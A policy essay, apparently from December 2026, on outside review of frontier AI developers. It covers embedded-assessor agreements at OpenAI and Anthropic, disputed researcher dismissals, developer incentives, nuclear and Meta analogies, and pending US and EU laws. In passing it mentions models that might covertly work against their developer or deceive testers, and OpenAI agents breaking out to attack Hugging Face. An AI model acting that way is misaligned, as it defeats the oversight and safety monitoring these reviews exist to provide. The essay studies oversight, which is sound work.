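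Anthropic has disclosed that it pays Accenture directly, and says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed this in June. Direct payment is defensible as a stopgap, since no pool exists and the open letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. The commercial partnership is harder to defend, because Anthropic could have paid a firm that doesn't sell Claude, though it might have struggled to find one with enough qualified people. Accenture's reports will probably be most useful where another evaluator, such as METR, can examine the same issues.

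### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under a White House accord. The Transluce row below comes from Transluce's post. The other rows come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by thezvi, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

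| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access to staff | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | People on an approved list; others through OpenAI | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
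| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; perhaps a broader review of monitoring later | Unclear | Unclear | METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers who can provide context | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Its own report, minus confidential material and anything about internal-only models |
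| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Findings as the work goes on |

The agreements offer assessors more access than outside testers used to get. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions and the final candidates for launch. Assessors can now also get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to engineers, though each gets only what OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs.

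OpenAI has kept considerable control over scope. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected, a scope OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Under the terms in Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. These reasons are legitimate in some cases, but together they could justify withholding almost any information.

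Goodfire has the least independent role, which thezvi describes as close to contract work. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned this down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't change whom the work is for.

Apollo has an unusual rule on conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, which is a statement by the company that the claim is true, or it can establish the fact independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or an engineer's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing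 statement out of the report if no accessible record confirms it.

The new terms on redactions are better than the summer's. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from the public summary of their monitoring pilot. Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to tell readers when cuts affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This may be the most useful term in any of the agreements, because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused to provide certain logs can discount the conclusions that depend on them.

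The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of Transluce's terms. Developers use their newest models internally first, and outsiders can test those models only if the developer gives them special access. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers and the released ones did not, the public report could mention only the released ones. The complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, but readers will have to trust the committee to act on anything left out of the public report.

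### The dispute over employee-like access

Several safety researchers argue that the November terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from raising safety complaints.

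Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed a few weeks earlier, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made a similar criticism.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access, saying that assessors get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

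The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no reason to understate what it negotiated. In its statements, OpenAI defends the access as deep and as a beginning, but does not say that it matches an employee's.

"Employee-like" is a poor standard for judging whether the access is adequate, because employees at a large company differ widely in what they can see, and many see less than these assessors will. METR proposed a more precise standard in October. According to Mother Jones, it said outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that standard, someone who studies whether models misbehave in training should see the training code but probably doesn't need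 the sales figures.

Colleagues use Slack to discuss problems that never reach a formal report, so reading their messages would help a reviewer find what nobody thought to mention. But it would also reveal hiring plans, unannounced products and staff members' private lives to people who may work inside a competitor next month. As a compromise, one cleared member of the review team could search only the channels that concern the systems under review. OpenAI could offer this in the second Transluce assessment, where the two sides have agreed to aim for broader and deeper access but have not settled the details.

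### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. Its research leaders said in a note of 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers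 after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. In their joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

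The public evidence can't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The company's account and theirs are partly compatible, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a company safer. OpenAI's claim of a further breach would matter a great deal if true, but nobody outside can test it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. The researchers have been more specific, but they also have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and they may not know everything the investigation found.

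Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so the strongest version of that fear was wrong, but the agreement's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Balesni says that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, which suggests that the company was already reluctant by then.

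Whoever is right about the dismissals, the safest course for other OpenAI employees is now to tell an assessor as little as possible. They know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without discussing the dismissals. A useful rule would list what staff may tell an assessor without asking, what needs approval, and who can give it. It would also state that nobody will be disciplined for answering an assessor's question honestly.

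The letter also recommended, more broadly, that the company honour the commitment to embedded auditors, keep frontier models monitorable, and preserve open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. According to a staff memo reported by The Wall Street Journal, a research leader said OpenAI "strongly agreed" with these three recommendations. All three are so general that the company could agree without changing anything.

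### Whether the developer has to answer

The published terms cover in detail what assessors may see and publish, but barely address what the developer must do with their recommendations. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce's post lists no requirement for the committee to reply to them or for OpenAI to respond to Transluce's recommendations.

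OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the company's protocols under six headings: scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication. None covers the company's response. OpenAI's September principles give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them, but this delay doesn't oblige it to act. The delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. It makes little sense for a finding about how managers made a decision, because there is no attacker to guard against and the delay mostly benefits the company.

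Anthropic's policy on reviews of its risk reports also doesn't require the company to answer recommendations, and the company admits that embedded evaluation has no reporting standard. Contracts between developers and assessors could include duties that neither side has disclosed, but outsiders can't hold a company to terms they haven't seen.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm a fact. With a small change, the same rule could cover recommendations. OpenAI would have, say, 30 days to accept, partly accept or refuse each one in writing, and would be free to refuse them all. Apollo could then publish each answer or report that OpenAI had not given one.

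## Why developers act on advice they may refuse

Anthropic revised parts of a risk report after METR questioned them, and OpenAI corrected a biology test on outside advice. No law obliged either company to do so. One explanation is that a developer is free to refuse advice but pays a price for refusing. The argument has four premises:

1. The review reveals something that outsiders value, such as whether the developer's monitor works.
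2. Outsiders can see when the developer refuses a recommendation.
3. Somebody who sees the refusal can impose a cost on the developer.
4. That cost is higher than the cost of complying.

If all four are true, a developer that cares only about its own interests will comply. Otherwise, the reviewer has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on giving advice the developer finds useful.

In practice a refusal may stay secret, and people who learn of it may do nothing. A self-interested developer therefore acts on a recommendation when

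b + v × s × k > c

where b is what the change is worth to the developer itself, v is the chance that a refusal becomes visible, s is the chance that somebody who sees it acts, k is the cost they would impose, and c is the cost of complying.

Suppose, with invented figures, that v is 50%, s is 20% and k is $50 million. Refusing then has an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer would spend $1 million on extending its monitor even if it saw no benefit. It would not accept a $100 million launch delay unless k exceeded $1 billion. If the recommendation is private and v is only 5%, the expected cost of refusing falls to $500,000, and the developer wouldn't extend the monitor either. Outside pressure can therefore get developers to make many cheap fixes, but they may still refuse recommendations that would change their plans.

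The argument also assumes that outsiders can tell whether a developer has complied or only appears to have. They can only punish what they see, so a developer may do just enough to look compliant. Faking compliance is harder when someone with access to the developer follows up.

### Advice that pays for itself

Developers will follow some advice without outside pressure, because the change is worth more to them than the resources it takes (b is greater than c). OpenAI had good reason to quickly fix the two vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, because an attacker could have used them against its customers. Advice can also save a developer from an embarrassing mistake, or give its safety staff support for a change they already wanted.

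But a developer's own interest covers only part of the harm its models could do. A hypothetical safeguard that costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster costing the public $10 billion is worth $100 million to society. A company that expected to pay a tenth of the damage would value the safeguard at $10 million and refuse to build it. A reviewer who easily gets vulnerabilities patched may therefore struggle to get this kind of safeguard built, even at an honest, well-run company.

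### Whether anyone outside would notice

Outsiders seem to want the information. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Erin Houchin called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That poll is weak evidence about safety reviews, since a voter worried about a data centre's electricity use would have given the same answer. People could also want to hear about a break-in without wanting to know whether a company closed a particular recommendation.

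Refusals are much harder to see. Most of the significant findings that Casper and his co-authors collected have no adequate public response, and OpenAI did not publish most of its reasons for rejecting advice on gpt-oss-120b. Government testing may also be getting less visible. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the American government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the scheme's framework secret, and that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. A developer could then refuse CAISI's advice without the public learning that CAISI had given any.

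### Boards and staff

A board can read the full report whether or not it is published. It can also dismiss the chief executive, which is a serious threat to the person who decides whether to accept a recommendation. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The dispute was not about a reviewer's advice, but a director who considers confronting a chief executive over safety will remember the outcome.

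Staff can put pressure on a company without waiting for the board. Experienced researchers are scarce, and those who best understand a serious warning may leave if the company ignores it. Staff can also take their concerns to outsiders. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose safety concerns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

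Even so, employees are an unreliable source of pressure. Many own shares in the company and would lose money if it delayed a launch, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers gave the rest a reason to keep quiet. Most employees never see a reviewer's recommendations. A developer could send them to all technical staff, though it would first have to remove details that an attacker could use.

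### Customers, insurers and investors

Business customers could require a developer to close high-priority recommendations before they renew a contract. They have reason to care. De Mooy notes that a government order shut down Anthropic's most capable models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, and customers discovered that they could lose a critical supplier without warning. But this risk mainly gives them a reason to want a second supplier. A bank that has built its software around one model would find it expensive to switch, and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Individual users have even less reason to read a 60-page review.

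An insurer can charge a careless developer more before anything goes wrong, which makes insurance an attractive way to put pressure on developers. But to set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. There are almost no past losses from AI catastrophes to base an estimate on, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer would cover. If an insurer excludes the risk altogether, the developer has no premium to reduce. Reviews could give insurers better information, but only if insurers can see the findings and what the developer did about them.

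Investors have plenty of power over frontier developers, which need large amounts of capital. A safety failure could destroy the value of investors' shares, but so could a long delay while a rival launches. They also can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does to other people. They will probably press developers to fix faults that could cause lawsuits or lost customers, and care less about very unlikely disasters.

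### Rivals and the threat of law

Competition can give a developer a reason to accept a recommendation, because a rival that accepts it can advertise that the developer refused. More often, competition makes compliance more expensive, because a developer that delays a launch to follow a recommendation loses customers to companies that launch on time.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, recounts how a company found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and told officials, who used an export control order in June 2026 to suspend access to the model worldwide. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently. The shutdown shows that the American government can hurt a developer badly at short notice. But Anthropic was not being punished for refusing a reviewer's recommendation, and the government never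 explained why it lifted the restrictions, so other developers couldn't learn which advice to follow.

De Mooy thinks developers cooperate with the voluntary federal scheme because they calculate that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This is the four-premise argument with the government imposing the consequences. The companies have not confirmed her inference, but it is plausible after a 19-day shutdown.

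New laws could impose larger and more lasting burdens. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

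The threat of law has two weaknesses as a way to get recommendations carried out. First, developers may not mind the law that results. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation, Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum told Broadband Breakfast. Second, a new law usually applies to the whole industry. A developer that refuses a recommendation may make regulation slightly more likely, but it keeps all the savings from refusing while its rivals bear most of the burden of regulation. The American nuclear industry faced the same problem and built an institution to deal with it.

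### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every American nuclear operator. By December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could ruin the rest.

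INPO has traditionally sent a team to each plant about every two years. The team, made up of INPO staff and people borrowed from other plants, spends around two weeks watching crews work and interviewing them. The borrowed evaluators can recognise a badly run control room because they have worked in control rooms themselves, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. The team lists areas for improvement, the plant replies with a plan, and the next team checks the results.

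INPO also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public sees neither the ratings nor the reports, but Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed chief executives how their companies compared. A chief executive's refusal was therefore visible to a few dozen people whose opinions mattered to that executive. This deals with the free-rider problem better than a general threat of regulation, because the embarrassment falls only on the company that refuses.

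Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes. An American appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. The court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold reports that INPO had provided voluntarily, partly because disclosure could make such reports harder to obtain. But confidentiality also means that people living near a plant can't find out how INPO rated it.

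A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. As the insurer's owners, the operators all help pay for any one operator's accident, so they have a further reason to object when another operator ignores advice.

INPO has no legal power, but the NRC licenses every commercial reactor, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. After the shutdown, early in 1988, INPO's president told the owner that its corporate management was at fault, and this peer pressure helped to remove the company's two top executives soon afterwards.

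American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90% in the 2000s, and none has had another accident like Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, as do the NRC, better equipment and longer experience, but nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. INPO and the NRC still missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

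### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board works mostly in public. Meta created it to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and the board published its first decisions in January 2021. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It may refuse the board's wider policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

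The board then publishes its own verdict on each recommendation. It separates recommendations that published information shows Meta has fully or partly implemented from those where Meta reports progress, claims to have done the work without publishing proof, or declines. Readers can therefore see where the only evidence is Meta's word. METR's item-by-item account of the gpt-oss-120b review was similar, but the board publishes its verdicts routinely and Meta can't veto them.

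In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it had made since 2021. That is a high rate for advice without legal force, but the changes vary widely in size. Some, such as telling users which rule they broke and translating the rules into more languages, are cheap and help Meta run its platforms.

The share of the board's recommendations that Meta accepted depends heavily on how partial acceptance is counted. In December 2022, the board made 32 recommendations on cross-check, a system that gave celebrities and politicians extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta promised to carry out 11 fully and 15 partly, continued to assess 1 and refused 5. The acceptance rate is 81% if partial acceptance counts as full, 58% if it counts as half and 34% if it is excluded. These were promises in Meta's first response, before anyone could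 check whether it had kept them.

Meta has refused the board's advice when the stakes were higher. In 2023, after Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened opponents with violence in a video, the board advised Meta to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta declined. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. A company can carry out most of a reviewer's recommendations and still make its largest decisions without consulting the reviewer.

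The board also depends on Meta for facts. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, the company declined to answer 7 of the board's 46 questions and answered 2 only in part. The board published those numbers, so readers could see that its information was incomplete.

### What AI developers lack

AI shares one condition with nuclear power in 1979. A disaster at one developer would probably bring new rules for all of them, so each has some interest in how the others behave. The leading developers are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But AI still lacks several things that gave INPO and the Oversight Board their influence:

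- **A regulator behind the reviewer.** No American agency licenses frontier models or inspects developers continuously. The government has used export controls to stop a model, but without published criteria.
- **An insurer that uses the results.** Frontier developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which ties the price of cover to a reviewer's rating.
- **Peers who can look inside.** Electricity companies mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, so an engineer from one could study another's plant without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer could hardly spend two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training code.
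- **Settled standards.** INPO's teams judge plants that use similar technology for decades. AI developers replace their systems within months, and reviewers still disagree about what a good monitor should catch.
- **A duty to respond in public.** Meta has to answer its board's recommendations by a deadline. The published terms for embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such duty.

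The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill met some of the same obstacles in 2011, when it recommended that oil companies create a safety body modelled on INPO. It acknowledged that oil companies compete and guard their technology in ways that nuclear operators do not.

The duty to respond would be the easiest of these to add, since a developer and a reviewer could write it into their next contract. It would make refusals visible, but AI would still need something like the NRC or the nuclear insurer that is willing to punish them.

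### Whether the law should stand behind reviews

People who prefer voluntary review argue that it can improve faster than law can. Nobody yet knows the best way to examine a frontier developer, and reviewers can change their methods after each attempt. A law written in 2023 might well have required tests of single models before release, which METR now considers much less promising than periodic assessments of whole companies. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested building on existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

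According to this view, voluntary review also gives reviewers more access, because a company will show an invited reviewer things that it would not show an inspector. METR saw the most capable internal models at four companies in early 2026 without any legal right to do so. If a reviewer's report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every document and sit in on every interview, and staff would then volunteer less. INPO keeps its reports confidential for the same reason.

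Supporters of legal backing reply that voluntary review lets the developer choose its reviewer and withdraw at any time. Sexton argues that society would not tolerate a right to withdraw in other safety-critical industries. He also notes that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers can now rewrite their own safety commitments whenever they wish. The AI Safety Index reported weakened pledges to pause development, which supports this complaint.

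The argument about access is stronger for interviews than for records, because a law can force a company to hand over its logs but can't make an engineer informally mention a vague worry. But voluntary access also has gaps. OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may approach freely, and METR could not get the broad scope it had proposed.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee an independent reviewer. Sexton warns that private verifiers could become rubber stamps if the companies they examine pay them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said at the event Keith covered that lawmakers in his state were trying to work out how to prevent such conflicts of interest if they made audits mandatory.

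ARI proposes introducing private verifiers in three stages. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Later, a government examiner and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine every area of risk. In the last stage, two private verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Officials would always conduct some examinations themselves, and only they would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate. If the two verifiers disagreed, the regulator would have to find out why, so a developer would gain little from hiring a lenient one. The plan's weakness is that it needs many qualified people. ARI is unsure whether a healthy market of private verifiers will ever emerge.

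Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, takes a position between the two camps. In its statement on the federal FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) argues that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them in place won't work. It wants the law to set the goal, licensed verifiers to compete to find better methods, and the government to be able to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves poor. This answers the objection about slow laws fairly well. But competition could also reward the verifier that causes its customers the least trouble, and the government may not discover poor work until something has gone wrong.

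Legal review can also protect developers. De Mooy wants the federal scheme to have published thresholds, a maximum review period, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic had few of these protections in June, when an informal process ended with a worldwide suspension. The American government has already used other powers when it objected to a model, which is relevant to any developer comparing voluntary review with legal review.

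The two sides could agree on more if they separated three duties: to undergo a review, to answer it, and to do what it recommends. A law that imposed only the first two would stop a developer from leaving or staying silent, while still letting reviewers revise their methods and sometimes be wrong. American law, for example, requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to the NTSB's recommendations but not to adopt them. Such a law would not be enough when a developer refuses to fix something that could kill people, so someone would also need the power to order a correction. It is harder to agree on who should hold that power and how certain of the danger they should have to be.

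### The law in December 2026

The table covers the main measures relevant to external review. "Response" means answering the reviewer's recommendations, not necessarily carrying them out.

| Measure | Legal status | Compels a review? | Compels a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise by six companies | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, once a year | None in the published summaries |
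| California SB 813, as introduced | Bill in the 2025–26 session | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Bill in the 2025–26 session | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code that supports a binding law | Only for companies that sign, with exceptions | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal bill | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers |

The heads of six companies signed the one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised controls on their models, an internal team to test the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the committee receives the auditor's reports and must ensure that the company fixes the problems identified. This promise to act on findings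 goes further than a duty to answer them, but no outsider can enforce it. The accord also sets no common testing method and leaves each company to find its own auditor.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with administration officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones CNA lists involves publishing the auditor's findings. The White House was also considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

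Illinois's law is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws that requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York, but that neither final law included it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in early July, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must pay an independent party to check annually whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

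The Illinois audit reviews compliance, not adequacy. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but mentions no duty to answer recommendations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, so the publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

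The two California bills would support external review without requiring it. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm the model later caused. Because the private body could withdraw the certificate, the developer would have had a financial reason to follow its advice. The main objection is that people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had been careless.

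AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. This could make conflicts of interest easier to spot, but the bill would not require developers to hire an auditor. The legislative session for both bills ended on 30 November 2026, so anything that had not become law would need a new bill. Broadband Breakfast's comparison of state laws, published five days earlier, lists SB 53 as California's frontier law and mentions neither bill.

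In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to independent external evaluation as well as their own. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could give developers less reason to help new evaluators start up.

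The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require developers to reply to each of an evaluator's recommendations. But the European Commission can demand information and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

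The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a complete review loop. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "large" developers as those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and "very large" developers as those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor could recommend improvements, but the developer would not have to respond.

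Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. According to the bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would report at least every six months, and this sequence would follow:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer describes in writing what it has done or will do about each recommended correction.
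2. Within 7 days of that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The government could order another assessment at any time to check whether the developer had made the corrections. A developer that failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would also have to describe in its report any material limits on its access, and officials could have the developer's redactions reviewed if they thought them too broad.

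The bill is much weaker when a developer replies on time and then does too little. The verifier could call the response inadequate, but under the original text the government could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier. The standard for adequacy is also questionable. A developer would meet it if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company with optimistic forecasts of the benefits could justify a great deal of risk.

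Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. That would make some recommendations binding. The original bill would have overridden state laws such as SB 315. The revisions would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished.

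Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may help a stricter version. Even so, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed in that time. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.
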